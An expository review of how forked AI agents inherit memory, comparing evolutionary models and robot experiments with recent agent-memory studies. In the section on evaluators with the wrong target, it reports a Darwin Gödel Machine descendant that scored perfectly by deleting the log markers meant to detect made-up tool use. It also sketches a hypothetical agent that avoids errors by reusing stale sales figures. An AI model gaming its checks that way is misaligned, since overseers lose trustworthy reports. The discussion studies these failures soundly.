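Lo and Zhao also consider what they call agent-directed evolution, in which agents in the maladapted lineage try out several changes before learning as usual. In each generation, an agent produces *n* variants of its behaviour. Each variant closes a random fraction of the gap, anywhere from zero to a maximum of ρ. An outside evaluator picks the variant closest to the best frequency, and the agent continues from that one. The long-run rate becomes

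−2 log(1 − λ) + 2G_n(ρ)

where G_n(ρ) is the average of −log(1 − ρU), and U is the largest of *n* random numbers between 0 and 1.

When λ is 0.10 and ρ is 0.5, a single variant per generation reduces the time to the 1% target from 22 generations to 6.2. Ten variants reduce it to 3.9, and twenty to about 3.7. Most of the improvement comes from the first variant, when the evaluator has nothing to choose between, because the model assumes that every variant moves in the right direction and closes a quarter of the gap on average. A real agent's first idea may well make things worse, and an evaluator would then be useful mainly for rejecting bad variants, which never occur in the model.

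Adding variants always increases the speed, but if ρ is below 1 it can add at most −2 log(1 − ρ) to the rate. An agent that also wants to save resources should stop adding variants much earlier. If each variant takes 5% of the resources of a generation of learning, and λ is 0.10, the number of variants that uses the fewest resources is nine when ρ is 1, five when ρ is 0.5 and three when ρ is 0.2. A developer may use far more when speed matters more than saving resources. Lo and Zhao give the example of OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. About 10,000 agents worked at once, shared what they found, and reached a solution in about 88 hours.

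### When the evaluator has the wrong target

So far the evaluator's target has been the best frequency. Lo and Zhao also prove a theorem about what happens when the target is wrong and both search and learning move the maladapted lineage towards it. Suppose the database accepts day-first 60% of the time, but the evaluator rewards agents for getting close to 55%.

The lineage keeps improving by the evaluator's measure, approaching 0.55 at the same long-run rate as it would approach a correct target. But its true regret stops falling at R_{0.60}(0.55), about 6% of the initial regret. More variants get the lineage there sooner but don't reduce the regret that remains.

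Selection can still correct the error, because in the model the number of copies depends on which format the database actually accepts. The adapted lineage, still at a frequency of 0.60, slowly outgrows the other. In the long run the population's regret falls at the rate 2R_{0.60}(0.55), or about 0.01. If the adapted lineage starts as one agent in 10,000, the population's regret takes roughly 1,900 generations to fall to 1% of its initial value. Selection alone would have taken 145 generations, because an agent that uses day-first 40% of the time is much easier to outcompete than one that uses it 55% of the time.

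The flawed evaluator can still be better than none. With it, the population's regret falls close to 6% of its initial level within a few generations. Under selection alone, regret would still be at 10% after 125 generations, so the company is better off with the slightly wrong target for more than a hundred generations.

A bigger mistake does more damage, but selection removes it sooner. If the evaluator's target were 0.30, the maladapted lineage would more than double its initial regret, and the adapted lineage would need only about 65 generations to bring the population's regret down to 1%. In the model, the errors that last longest are small ones that do the population little harm in each generation.

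Real evaluators can be wrong in ways that a single number doesn't capture. Lo and Zhao cite a case from the Darwin Gödel Machine, in which the evaluation used markers in an agent's log to detect made-up tool use. One descendant got a perfect score by removing the markers.

Forks might not get even the slow correction, because it requires both a lineage that already behaves correctly and copying that depends on real results. If every fork descends from an agent that learned from the faulty evaluator, there may be no correct lineage left to spread. And if the engineer uses the same evaluator to decide which agents to copy, selection will reinforce the mistake. For example, a company might rank its database agents by how few errors their queries produce. An agent that reused last month's sales figures would send no queries and so produce no errors, and the company would copy it along with its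 note recommending that agents reuse old figures. The rankings would not reveal the problem, so someone would have to compare the reported sales with the company's actual receipts to find it.

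## When the environment changes between parent and offspring

Real databases change more often than the environment in Lo and Zhao's model, which changes only once. Suppose the company moves to a new system the night before the engineer makes the fork, and the new system requires dates to be written with the day first. The fork starts with a note that is now wrong, so a fresh instance with no note could well write its first correct query sooner.

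The same thing can happen without any change to the database if the engineer sends the fork to a region where the database has different rules. Either way, the fork inherits lessons learned in circumstances different from its own. Whether inheritance still helps depends on how often this happens and how much harm an outdated lesson does compared with the benefit of a current one.

### When passing on information raises growth

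Rivoire and Leibler (2013), in *A Model for the Generation and Transmission of Variations in Evolution*, worked out mathematically which ways of inheriting natural selection would favour. In each generation *t*, the environment has a best value *x*_t for some trait. For giraffes, it might be the neck length that suits the height of the trees. An individual whose trait has the value φ leaves, on average,

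exp(r − (φ − x_t)²/2)

offspring. The constant *r* is the highest growth rate the species can reach, and an individual falls further below it the worse its trait fits. The best value then shifts:

x_{t+1} = a·x_t + random change

Here *a*, between 0 and 1, measures how closely one generation's environment resembles the next. If *a* is near 1, the trees are about as tall as they were in the parents' day. If *a* is 0, the height of the parents' trees doesn't help predict the height of the calves' trees.

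Rivoire and Leibler compared two populations whose members each get a rough reading of the current environment. In the "plasticity" population, an individual uses the reading to adjust its own trait but doesn't pass it on. In the "Lamarckism" population, an individual passes the reading to its offspring but doesn't use it. They compared the populations by long-run growth rate, because the population with the higher rate almost surely outnumbers the other eventually. Lamarckism did better when *a* was high, and plasticity did better when it was low. The crossover point depended on the noise levels, but the pattern held for all eight combinations they tried.

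An agent can use a discovery and also pass it on, so it doesn't face quite this choice, but the engineer has to decide whether the copy should rely on what its parent found. In the same environment, the answer is simple if all members of the population are identical and parents know exactly what suited them. Growth then falls short of *r* by half the average squared gap between the offspring's trait and the best value. Let *V* be the long-run variance of the best value. Copying the parent's value reduces growth by (1 − *a*)*V* per generation, while always using the long-run average reduces it by *V*/2. Copying therefore gives higher growth than using the average only if *a* is above one half.

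Offspring could also compromise by moving only a fraction *a* of the way from the average towards their parents' value. They then lose (1 − a²)V/2, which is never more than they would lose by ignoring their parents. The table gives the growth lost per generation when *V* is 1.

| Similarity of successive environments (*a*) | Copy the parents | Ignore the parents | Compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
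| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

In this setting, old information only does harm when the offspring trust it more than they should.

How much they should trust it also depends on what they can find out for themselves. Rivoire and Leibler solved this exactly for an extreme case, in which only individuals with precisely the right trait reproduce. The best value for the offspring to adopt is

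(1 − K)·a·γ + K·y, where K = C/(C + E)

Here γ is the inherited value and *y* is a direct but unreliable reading of the new environment. *C* is the variance of the random change between generations, and *E* is the variance of the error in the reading. If the two variances are equal, the reading and the inherited value get equal weight. If *E* is four times *C*, the reading gets a weight of 0.2. Engineers know this rule as the Kalman filter and use it in guiding aircraft to combine the plane's last known state with imperfect sensor readings. An agent in a stable workplace with vague feedback should therefore rely mostly on its notes. If the database returns clear error messages, the agent can drop a contradicted note at once.

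The model also suggests when something like the Weismann barrier would be useful. Rivoire and Leibler let an individual's developed trait influence what it transmits, and looked for the level of influence that gave the fastest growth. The best level was zero when successive environments were unrelated, because parents then had nothing useful to transmit. It was also zero when the environment was constant, because any departure from the inherited value was then an accident of development, and passing it on would add errors. Rivoire and Leibler suggest that a barrier suits traits that face unchanging demands, such as those controlled by the "housekeeping" genes that keep every cell running. Frozen weights fit this pattern loosely, since much of what they contain, such as grammar and arithmetic, doesn't change from one job to the next.

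The model doesn't account for the resources that any inheritance mechanism needs. This omission is serious for animals but less so for agents, because copying a notes file takes almost no resources.

### Early computer experiments

David Ackley and Michael Littman of Bellcore, a telephone research company, studied this question in the early 1990s. They bred programs to solve problems on a computer with 16,000 processors, each holding 64 programs, for a total of about a million. Every program had a "gene" and a working copy of it, called the "body", which changed during the program's life. Successful programs passed on the original gene in the Darwinian run and the improved body in the Lamarckian run.

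According to *Out of Control*, Lamarckian evolution found solutions almost twice as good as Darwinian evolution did, at least on complicated problems. Ackley told a room of scientists that Lamarck "just blows the doors off of Darwin!" He and Littman could use Lamarckian inheritance because the body was a modified copy of the gene, so nobody had to work out which genetic change would produce a given improvement.

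Each of Ackley and Littman's programs faced the same problem as its parent, which is the easiest case for inheritance, but inheriting improvements can go wrong even then. Whitley, Gordon and Mathias (1994), in *Lamarckian evolution, the Baldwin effect and function optimization*, studied programs that search for the highest value of a mathematical function. These programs first improve each candidate solution by local search, making small changes that raise the function's value. The Lamarckian version then passes on the improved solution. The other version passes on the original but counts the improvement towards the candidate's chance of reproducing, as in the Baldwin effect.

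For some functions, the Lamarckian search settled on a solution that was only the best in its neighbourhood, while the Baldwinian search found the best overall. In a landscape with a broad, low hill some distance from a high peak, if every candidate climbs the nearest slope and its offspring start from the top, most of the population may soon be on the low hill, with none left on the ground between. If offspring start from their parents' original positions instead, the population stays spread over more of the landscape.

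Later work suggests that this danger depends heavily on the problem. *Empirical Investigation of the Benefits of Partial Lamarckianism* tested searches that wrote back improvements for only some of the candidates. Neither writing back every improvement nor writing back none was consistently faster, and writing back improvements for 20% or 40% of candidates gave the best worst-case results. *A Fresh Look at Lamarckian Evolution and the Baldwin Effect* compared the methods on graphs from six datasets and found that both the Lamarckian and Baldwinian versions clearly beat ordinary Darwinian search.

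In *Evolving Learnable Neural Networks under Changing Environments with Various Rates of Inheritance*, Sasaki and Tokoro (1999) evolved small neural networks that had to learn which materials were food and which were poison. Learning altered a network's connections during its life, and Sasaki and Tokoro varied how much of this alteration its offspring inherited. When the environment changed, populations that inherited less were more stable and adapted better, and the population that inherited none of its parents' learning did best.

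Paenke and colleagues (2007) reached a similar conclusion with another simulation in *On the Adaptive Disadvantage of Lamarckianism in Rapidly Changing Environments*. Lamarckian inheritance helped a population adapt quickly to new conditions but could leave it less prepared for the next change. Paenke and colleagues offer this as one reason such inheritance is rare in nature.

At least one early experiment disagreed with Sasaki and Tokoro. In *Evolutionary System for the Computer Screening of the Coding Regions*, Maeshiro and Wada (1994) evolved neural networks to find the places in human DNA where a cell cuts and rejoins its genetic messages. The networks that inherited learning predominated even when the environment changed. This is fairly weak evidence, because Maeshiro and Wada ran only three simulations and thought they needed more. The results may also differ because the two tasks changed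 in different ways. An inherited appetite becomes dangerous when food turns into poison, but other changes might leave most of what a parent learned intact.

### Robots on changing ground

Evolutionary robotics allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can switch the inheritance of learning on and off while keeping everything else the same. In *Lamarck's Revenge*, Luo, Miras and colleagues (2023) simulated robots made of blocks and hinges that had to travel through a series of target points. Both bodies and controllers evolved, and each new robot spent 280 trials improving its controller. Its offspring could inherit the improved settings in the Lamarckian system but not in the Darwinian one.

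After 30 generations, the Lamarckian populations were about 25% fitter on average than the Darwinian ones. They had reached the Darwinian populations' final level by around generation 14. Lamarckian newborn robots also did better before any training of their own, except in the first few generations. The ground stayed the same throughout, so this result resembles Ackley and Littman's.

In *Lamarckian Inheritance Improves Robot Evolution in Dynamic Environments* (2024), Luo, Miras and colleagues then switched the ground between flat and rugged. The ground started as one or the other and switched zero, two or five times in 30 generations, which made six settings. Each system ran ten times in each setting, and the Lamarckian system did better in all six. In the hardest setting, which started on rugged ground and switched five times, its populations finished about 33% fitter.

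The Lamarckian robots still lost fitness suddenly when flat ground became rugged, but they recovered in the next generation. The Darwinian robots declined more gradually, for a generation or two longer, and had trouble recovering. Neither group lost much when rugged ground became flat. Luo and colleagues suggest that robots may adapt too closely to easy ground, making what they learned there less useful when conditions get harder. An agent that wrote all its notes during simple jobs might have the same problem.

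Each of these robots carries controller settings for every position where a joint could be, including positions its own body doesn't use. A descendant with a different body may use settings that its parent never needed. In this way, the settings resemble an agent's notes file.

Luo and colleagues also built physical versions of four of the best robots and ran them on both kinds of ground. Moving from simulation to the real world is another change of environment, and performance fell by about 35% for the Lamarckian robots and 47% for the Darwinian ones. With so few robots, that difference is only suggestive.

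### When the offspring has a different body

An inherited controller can also fail because the offspring's body differs from the parent's. Muff, Miras and Eiben (2026), in *Limits of Lamarckian Evolution Under Pressure of Morphological Novelty*, tested this on flat ground that never changed. They selected robots to reproduce by distance travelled in some populations, and by both distance and how unusual the robot's body was in others. Rewarding unusual bodies pushed offspring to differ from their parents. Muff and colleagues ran each kind of selection 20 times with the inheritance of learning and 20 times without it.

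A Lamarckian robot inherited the state of its parent's search for a good controller, including which combinations of settings had worked together. If the offspring had an extra hinge, the program matched the parts both bodies shared and started the new part from zero.

When only distance was rewarded, the Lamarckian robots travelled significantly further than the Darwinian ones (p = 0.039). When unusual bodies were rewarded too, the Lamarckian robots' lead was no longer significant (p = 0.136). The reward for unusual bodies significantly reduced the distance Lamarckian robots travelled (p = 0.016), but the reduction for Darwinian robots fell just short of significance (p = 0.071). These last two p-values are too close to show by themselves that the Lamarckian robots lost more distance.

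The better evidence comes from each robot's first attempt, before it had learned anything. Muff and colleagues split the offspring into two groups by how similar their bodies were to their parents'. Under Lamarckian inheritance, the more similar offspring did much better on their first attempt. Under Darwinian inheritance, where every controller started from random settings, similarity made little difference. One would expect this if a learned controller is useful mainly to a body like the one that learned it.

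### Conflicting changes and a sensor

*Lamarckian Inheritance in Dynamic Environments*, by Ege de Bruin and two colleagues at the University of Oslo, tries to explain why Sasaki and Tokoro found inherited learning harmful while Luo and colleagues found it beneficial. It proposes that inherited learning is a disadvantage only if the changes in the environment are both conflicting and unpredictable. A change is conflicting if behaviour that worked before now makes things worse, and unpredictable if the robot cannot tell which behaviour the new environment calls for.

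The robots in these experiments were simulated soft bodies, made of up to 25 small squares, some of which could stretch and shrink. Each population had 100 robots and ran for 100 generations, with 20 runs per setting. The robots learned by either Bayesian optimisation or reinforcement learning. Bayesian optimisation tries widely different controllers and builds a statistical estimate of which others might work. Reinforcement learning starts with one controller and adjusts it as the robot moves. Under Lamarckian inheritance, a robot using Bayesian optimisation spent the first eight of its 50 lifetime tests on its parent's eight best controllers. A robot using reinforcement learning inherited a single controller and adjusted it.

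On rugged ground, inheritance helped no matter how much of the terrain changed between generations, though it helped most when nothing changed. The changes were unpredictable but didn't require conflicting skills, since a robot that can cross one set of bumps can probably cross another.

The next environment was flat, but the robots had to travel right in one generation and left in the next, and they could not sense which direction was required. After the switch, a parent's controller would carry its offspring equally far in the wrong direction, so the better the parent had done, the worse its controller worked for the offspring. Darwinian inheritance now did better than Lamarckian inheritance with both learning methods. Lamarckian robots using reinforcement learning did worst. Those using Bayesian optimisation were affected less, probably because they went on to try quite different controllers.

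De Bruin and colleagues then gave the robots an extra sensor that indicated the direction of the goal. The Lamarckian robots improved a great deal and overtook the Darwinian ones, which gained nothing from the sensor. Lamarckian robots using reinforcement learning went from the worst result to the best. The benefit took a few generations to appear because the lineage first had to learn to use the sensor to choose between moving left and right. After that, offspring could inherit a controller that worked in both directions.

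This explanation fits the older results well. In Sasaki and Tokoro's world, a change that made food poisonous would be conflicting, and a network that had inherited the wrong appetite might get no warning before it ate. But the Oslo experiments included only one example of conflicting change, an extreme one in which the direction reversed every generation. Muff and colleagues say nobody yet knows how fast or how large a change has to be before Lamarckian inheritance stops helping.

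The reversal was also regular, so each robot had the same goal as its grandparent. A lineage that had kept its grandparents' controllers and alternated between them would have needed no sensor. The robots could inherit only what their parents had learned, whereas an AI agent can keep old notes alongside new ones.

### What carries over to forks

A fork is about as similar to its parent as an offspring can be. It runs on the same weights, so it will interpret a note much as its parent would have. Muff and colleagues' work with robots supports the general idea that inherited learning is more useful when parent and offspring are similar. Applying this to language models is an inference, and the advantage could shrink if an operator moved the memory to a different model.

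Similarity doesn't protect forks from a changed database and may make matters worse, because 100 forks with the same outdated note may all make the same mistake at once. In Rivoire and Leibler's model, when successive environments have little in common, selection favours random variation that individuals don't pass on. By analogy, an engineer who expects frequent changes might start a few agents without notes, or have them try something different. None of these studies tested that on agents.

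A fork also has more freedom than a robot to disregard what it inherits. A robot that inherits one controller starts out moving the way its parent moved. An agent may never retrieve a note that is irrelevant to its task, and if it does, it can decide that the note doesn't apply. The results with Bayesian optimisation give this some support, since inheritance did less damage when the robot treated its parent's controllers as options to test. Robot experiments can't show whether a language model will set aside a note that conflicts with what it sees.

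The agent also needs some sign that the note is wrong. If the database rejects year-month-day dates after the change, the error message serves as the direction sensor. But if the database used to read 05/12/2026 as 5 December and now reads it as 12 May, the query still works and the fork reports the wrong day's sales. This change is both conflicting and, for the fork, unpredictable.

The parent can help by writing down when its lesson applies. Instead of "this database requires year-month-day order", it could write "version 3 of this database requires year-month-day order; check the version first". The fork then inherits a rule that covers the change. The robot result shows that offspring can benefit from inheriting a behaviour that depends on a signal, once their parents have learned to use the sensor that detects it. It is only an inference that a written condition would work as well, because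 the fork must be able to see the version number and must check it.

### A note on an interface that changes every *k* generations

Suppose a series of agents, each forked from the previous one, works with a software interface whose commands change every *k* generations, just before a new generation starts. In this example, which uses invented times, a fresh instance needs ten minutes to read the documentation and learn the commands. A fork that inherits a correct note about the commands needs no time. A fork that inherits an outdated note wastes 25 minutes on commands that fail, then spends ten minutes reading the documentation and correcting the note.

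Without inheritance, every generation loses ten minutes. With inheritance, one generation in every *k* loses 35 minutes and the others lose nothing. If *L* is the time to learn the commands and *S* is the extra time wasted by an outdated note, inheritance saves time when

(L + S)/k < L, or k > 1 + S/L

With these numbers, inheritance helps only if *k* is above 3.5. If the commands change every generation, the note is always wrong and inheritance more than triples the cost. If they change every four generations, inheritance helps slightly, and if they change every ten, it cuts the cost by about two-thirds.

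The parent could also record the version number in the note. Checking the version takes each fork one minute, but a fork that finds a new version can go straight to the documentation. The average time per fork is then 1 + 10/k minutes.

| Generations between changes (*k*) | No inheritance | Plain note | Note with version number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 min | 35 min | 11 min |
| 2 | 10 min | 17.5 min | 6 min |
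| 4 | 10 min | 8.8 min | 3.5 min |
| 10 | 10 min | 3.5 min | 2 min |
| 25 | 10 min | 1.4 min | 1.4 min |
| 50 | 10 min | 0.7 min | 1.2 min |

With the version number, inheritance is worthwhile from *k* = 2 and nearly harmless at *k* = 1. Above 25 generations, the forks spend more time checking than they save.

Silent failures affect the result much more. If the old commands still run after a change but return the wrong data, an agent may have to redo four hours of work once somebody notices. In that case, inheriting a plain note is worthwhile only if *k* is above 25. If nobody notices for three generations, each fork passes the outdated note to the next, each of the three loses four hours, and *k* has to be above 73. A version number is far more useful here, because checking it still takes only a minute.

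The length of a generation matters as well as the rate of change. *Early in life effects and heredity* argues that selection in animals should favour individuals that adjust for themselves when conditions change within a generation, and parents that prepare their young when conditions last longer than that. For example, some mothers pass on antibodies against a current parasite and stop when the parasite disappears from the habitat.

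An engineer can choose how long a generation lasts. If the interface changes once a month and the engineer forks the agent daily, *k* is about 30, and even the plain note saves time as long as failures are obvious. If the engineer forks only twice a year, the interface changes about six times during each generation, so a correct note at the start spares the fork one of its seven rounds of learning.

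## What experiments with language-model agents show

That example used invented times. To measure how much inheritance helps real agents, an experimenter has to rule out two other reasons scores might rise from one generation to the next. The first is selection. If an operator copies only the best agents, along with whatever made them good, the average score rises even if no agent has learned anything. The second is extra computing, because an agent that gets five tries at a task will usually beat an agent that gets one.

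### A clean test

A clean test would give several groups of agents the same weights, the same tasks and the same total budget of tokens, the small units of text a model reads and writes. Tokens a parent uses to learn would count against its descendants' budget.

| Group | What a new agent starts with | How the operator picks parents |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh | Empty memory | No parents |
| Selection only | The notes its parent started with | By score |
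| Inheritance only | Everything in its parent's memory | At random |
| Selection and inheritance | Everything in its parent's memory | By score |
| Scrambled | Its parent's memory with the content garbled | At random |

Fresh agents would spend their spare budget on more attempts, so they would also benefit from extra computing. The selection-only group needs variety to select from, so the experimenter could have the model write different starting notes for each agent before any agent tries a task.

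The difference between the inheritance-only and fresh groups is the value of inherited memory, and choosing parents by score shows how much selection adds. The scrambled group shows whether agents use the content of their notes or do better when given any text at all. The final tasks should be new to the parents, since otherwise a fork could repeat an old answer. The experimenter should also start with many parents, in case one happens to learn something unusually useful.

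None of the experiments below is this complete, and none has a selection-only group. Lo and Zhao's contrast between 145 generations and 22 is therefore untested in language-model agents.

### Copying the best player's memory

In *FORGE*, Bogdanov, Lung and colleagues (2026) studied a population of agents playing CAGE-2, a simulation in which an agent defends a computer network against an attacker for 30 steps. When an agent fails, a second agent running on the same model turns the record of the game into rules, worked examples or both for the first agent's prompt. Between stages, FORGE copies the best performer's memory to the rest of the population. It also freezes, or "graduates", agents whose results have settled.

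The weights never change and all the agents run on the same model, so giving a weak agent the winner's memory is much like replacing it with a fork of the winner.

Bogdanov and colleagues compared FORGE with agents that had no memory and with agents using Reflexion, each of which learned only from its own failures. FORGE did better in all 12 combinations of four models and three kinds of memory. Its average scores were 1.7 to 7.7 times better than with no memory, and 29% to 72% better than with Reflexion. Scores in this game are penalties, so "7.7 times better" presumably means that the average penalty fell to about an eighth. The share of disastrous games, with scores below −100, fell to about 1% in the best case.

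The comparison with Reflexion is more useful because both groups learn. When Bogdanov and colleagues switched off graduation, the gains remained, so they attribute them to copying. But FORGE always copies the best memory, which combines inheritance with selection, and Bogdanov and colleagues describe the memory as evolving through "reflection and competitive selection". FORGE also chooses that memory from a whole population's games, while a Reflexion agent has only its own games to draw on. Copying a randomly chosen agent's memory would have shown how much of the gain came from selecting the best one.

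Worked examples gave the best scores with three of the four models, but rules used about 40% fewer tokens. The models that had done worst without memory gained the most. These results come from one game against one type of attacker, and the agents played the same game they had learned from.

### Separating memory from retries

To test SimSkill's finished memory, Liu and colleagues wrote two sets of 40 new traffic-simulation tasks, the second much harder than the first. They stopped SimSkill from adding to its memory during the test. A separate session of Claude Opus 5 reran the simulations and decided whether each task was complete.

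SimSkill's critic and retries could also give it an advantage over plain Claude Code, so Liu and colleagues ran two of the models on the easier set with parts of the system removed.

| Tasks completed, out of 40 | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Qwen3.7-Max |
|---|---|---|
| Plain Claude Code | 34 | 13 |
| Critic and retries, no memory | 34 | 16 |
| With knowledge pages | 35 | 19 |
| With skills | 37 | 20 |
| With both | 38 | 23 |

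The second row separates the effect of the critic and retries from that of the memory, a control that most studies of this kind lack. Qwen completed ten more tasks with the full system than with plain Claude Code, and three of those came from the critic and retries. DeepSeek completed four more, all after the memory was added. Skills helped slightly more than pages, and the gain from using both equaled the sum of their separate gains. With only 40 tasks, though, a difference of four could easily be due to chance.

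On the harder set, the full system raised DeepSeek from 19 completed tasks to 27 and Qwen from none to two. Liu and colleagues didn't repeat the breakdown for this set, so the critic may account for some of the gain.

On the easier set, adding both pages and skills also raised the median cost of a task, from $0.49 to $0.78 for DeepSeek and from $1.03 to $1.84 for Qwen. An equal-budget test would have let plain Claude Code spend the difference on second attempts. But DeepSeek's median cost was even higher with pages alone ($1.31) or skills alone ($1.41), so having both seems to have saved it some fruitless exploration.

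*Phronix* (Devarajan, Rajesh and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger gains, but they are harder to interpret. Phronix is an add-on for coding agents that turns their experience into skills and small tools. The experiment used 30 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, each a real change to an open-source program, with tests that decide whether the change works. Some agents began with an empty store of skills and tools, and others inherited the store that the first group had filled.

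| Share of tasks solved | gpt-5.4 | gpt-5.5 | gpt-5.6-sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without Phronix, one attempt | 29% | 27% | 65% |
| Empty store, up to five attempts | 67% | 74% | 88% |
| Inherited store, up to five attempts | 91% | 87% | 89% |

Retrying alone might explain the rise from the first row to the second. If attempts were independent, an agent that succeeds 29% of the time would solve about 82% of tasks (1 − 0.71⁵) within five attempts, provided that it had some signal of when to stop. The real figure would be lower because an agent may fail the much harder tasks every time, but it could still be close to 67%. Devarajan and colleagues' cost comparison assumes five attempts for the agents without Phronix, although they measured only one.

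Retries explain much less of the third row, because agents with an inherited store needed only 1.05 to 1.08 attempts per solved task. But the store came from the same 30 tasks. Devarajan and colleagues intend this, and describe the solution as "replayed rather than searched for again". Replaying solutions would help a company that wants the same sales report every month, but the result doesn't show that a fork would do better on a new task.

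### Do agents use the content of their notes?

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, ran experiments much like the scrambled group in the clean test. They studied four systems that learn through memory and altered both the raw experience the agents received (full records of earlier successful attempts) and the condensed experience (short lessons that a model had drawn from such records). They removed these texts, shuffled or corrupted them, swapped in irrelevant ones, or replaced them with strings of meaningless symbols.

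On most tasks, agents did substantially worse when the raw records were removed or replaced with irrelevant ones. Corrupting or removing the lessons usually made almost no difference.

The records might have made the lessons redundant. Zhao and colleagues checked this with ReasoningBank, a system that keeps only lessons. Removing the lessons lowered the success rate on all four groups of web tasks, but replacing them with corrupted, irrelevant or meaningless ones left it about the same, and occasionally slightly higher. Much of the improvement may therefore have come from having a block of text in the prompt, although in a comparison of forks with fresh instances it would have looked like the effect of inherited knowledge.

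The pattern held for Qwen3 models from 1.7 billion to 32 billion parameters and for newer models such as Gemini 3 Pro. The main exceptions were some knowledge-heavy tests, where raw and condensed experience mattered about equally.

Zhao and colleagues suggest three causes: many lessons are too vague to guide an action, models rely more on the immediate context than on retrieved material, and for some tasks a model already knows enough. The first and third should affect the date note less than most lessons, because the note is specific and the model couldn't have learned this company's format in training. Nobody has tested this directly, but it would help explain why SimSkill's memory worked, since its skills often include scripts that an agent can run.

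The result also affects what an engineer should copy. A fork that receives the whole conversation gets the raw experience, but a clone that receives only a curated notes file gets a condensed version. If agents rely mainly on raw records, the clone may lose more than the engineer expects. FORGE's results are consistent with this, since worked examples usually beat rules.

### What Organon's workers could use

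*Organon* (Ahmed, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed account of which memories are useful to a successor. The agent it describes, also called Organon, searches for better programs by sending out workers that each write one candidate. A worker starts from an earlier candidate's program and learns about other attempts only through Organon. Organon can rewrite its own methods during the search, and it changed how it handled memory in all 21 runs that Ahmed and colleagues analysed.

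Some of these changes fixed cases where memories had never reached the workers. In one run, the digest of past attempts kept only the first line of each report, which was always the same stock sentence about verification. In another, workers received a candidate's ID number instead of its report. In one run, Organon also switched from storing the last 2,000 characters of each report to the first 6,000, because the opening summaries were more informative.

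Organon also changed the kind of memory it gave workers. On a box-stacking problem, it gave them written descriptions of other strong designs, then switched to the complete programs after two attempts produced no improvement. In a third run, it told each worker which edits others had already tried on the same parent program. Workers editing different parent programs still repeated one another's ideas, so Organon extended the list to the program's whole ancestry and then began checking for repeats across the entire run.

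The clearest case is a problem in which 26 circles have to fit inside a square with the largest possible sum of their radii. Organon had been passing on programs that search for an arrangement, but not the arrangements they found. The programs' results depended on elapsed time, so rerunning the best program didn't reproduce its best arrangement. Over 17 attempts, the total rose by less than 0.0001. Organon then began giving workers the centres and radii of the 26 circles as numbers, and the total rose from 2.6287 to 2.6353.

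Ahmed and colleagues warn that each run is a single history in which many changes overlap, so an improvement after a change doesn't prove that the change caused it. They compared Organon with three other search systems, using the same model for nearly all candidates and allowing each system up to 100 candidates per problem. Organon did best on all ten programming-contest problems, and its average score was 20.5% higher than the next best system's. It finished slightly behind two of the other systems on the circles.

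The other systems also build new programs from earlier ones, so this comparison doesn't test inheritance against no inheritance. The systems also use different amounts of total computing, because the limit of 100 candidates doesn't cover Organon's analysis of its own history.

### Skills written by agents and by people

*SkillsBench* (2026) describes a direct test of inherited skills. An agent writes skills for a task in one session, and a fresh agent then attempts the task with those skills but without seeing the first agent's reasoning. In all three set-ups, agents did 8.1 to 11.5 percentage points worse with these skills than with none. Skills that people had written and curated raised the pass rate by 18.2 to 24.8 points. *SoK* (2026), a survey of agent skills, gives earlier figures from the same benchmark, with a loss of 1.3 points for agents' own skills and a gain of 16.2 for curated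 ones.

*FinSkillBench* (2026) reports a similar failure on investment-management tasks. Excluding one model, Phi-4, agents loaded the skills they had written in 97.7% of episodes, so they weren't failing to find them. The skills took up context and extra turns but rarely made the answers more accurate.

These results are evidence against agents' ability to write useful instructions, but they may be only weak evidence against inheriting experience. In *SkillsBench*, the first session is used to write skills, not to solve the task and learn from the result. In *FinSkillBench*, the agent writes down a procedure within the same episode. Skills produced this way may contain little that wasn't already in the model. Similarly, if the database agent had written a guide to the database before sending its first query, it might well have recommended writing dates as 05/12/2026.

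Agents do better when they can test and revise their skills. *Skill∞* (2026) describes a method that repeatedly tests and revises skills, and also improves its own procedure for revising them. The paper gives these results on 83 tasks from the same benchmark.

| Skills available to the agent | Pass rate |
|---|---|
| None | 45.5% |
| Written by an agent without this method | 42.9% |
| Written by people | 56.4% |
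| Skill∞ without improvement of its own procedure | 55.9% |
| Skill∞ in full | 60.7% |

Skills that an agent has refined can therefore match or beat those written by people on average, but the results varied widely between subjects. Skill∞ reached 92% on mathematics, compared with 40% for human-written skills, but there were only five mathematics tasks. Human-written skills did better in cybersecurity, science and finance, and in finance Skill∞ scored slightly below an agent with no skills. The method builds skills for particular tasks, so a fork with a different job might gain less. The agents without skills also didn't get the computing that went into the refinement.

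*MUSE-Autoskill* reports that an agent performed better with its own skills than with none, but worse than with human-written ones. Together, the studies suggest that a company shouldn't let forks inherit an untested skill just because an agent wrote it confidently.

Memory may also add little when an agent's tools change. *EvoHarnessBench* (2026) measures how well agents keep their performance on earlier tasks as their tools evolve. Memory helped single agents do this, but no team with a memory system did better than a team without memory, whose performance on earlier tasks rose by 2.3%. The benefit of accumulated experience also varied with how the team stored and shared it.

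### Moving memory to another model

A company that upgrades its model will want to know whether the old agents' notes still work. A different model should be able to use the notes if they are useful on their own, but if their benefit depends on the weights of the model that wrote them, they should work best for that model.

In SimSkill's experiment, Claude Opus 5 did most of the learning and three other models used the memory. DeepSeek and Qwen benefited, so notes can stay useful to a model with different weights. GLM-5.2 completed one fewer task with SimSkill than with plain Claude Code on the easier set and the same number on the harder one. But on the easier set its median cost fell by about 31% and its median time by about 52%, so SimSkill may have reduced how much it had to explore without enabling it to solve anything new. Liu and colleagues think the differences between models depend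 on how reliably each one follows long instructions, uses tools and acts on what it retrieves.

In *SkillOS* (2026), a small model, Qwen3-8B, curated a library of skills that several frozen models used. Training the curator raised success on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, by 7.9 points when a frozen Qwen3-8B used the skills and by 9.5 points when the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro did. Skills evidently don't have to come from the model that uses them. However, the training changed the curator's weights, so this wasn't inheritance with entirely frozen weights.

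To measure the effect of pairing, an experimenter would have two models, A and B, each build a memory and then each use both. If AB is the gain that model B gets from A's memory, and so on, then

pairing effect = (AA + BB) − (AB + BA)

This is zero if neither model has a special advantage with its own notes, even if one writes or reads notes better than the other. Liu and colleagues' experiment lacks AA because they never tested Claude Opus 5 with the memory it had built. They also didn't test any memory built by the other models.

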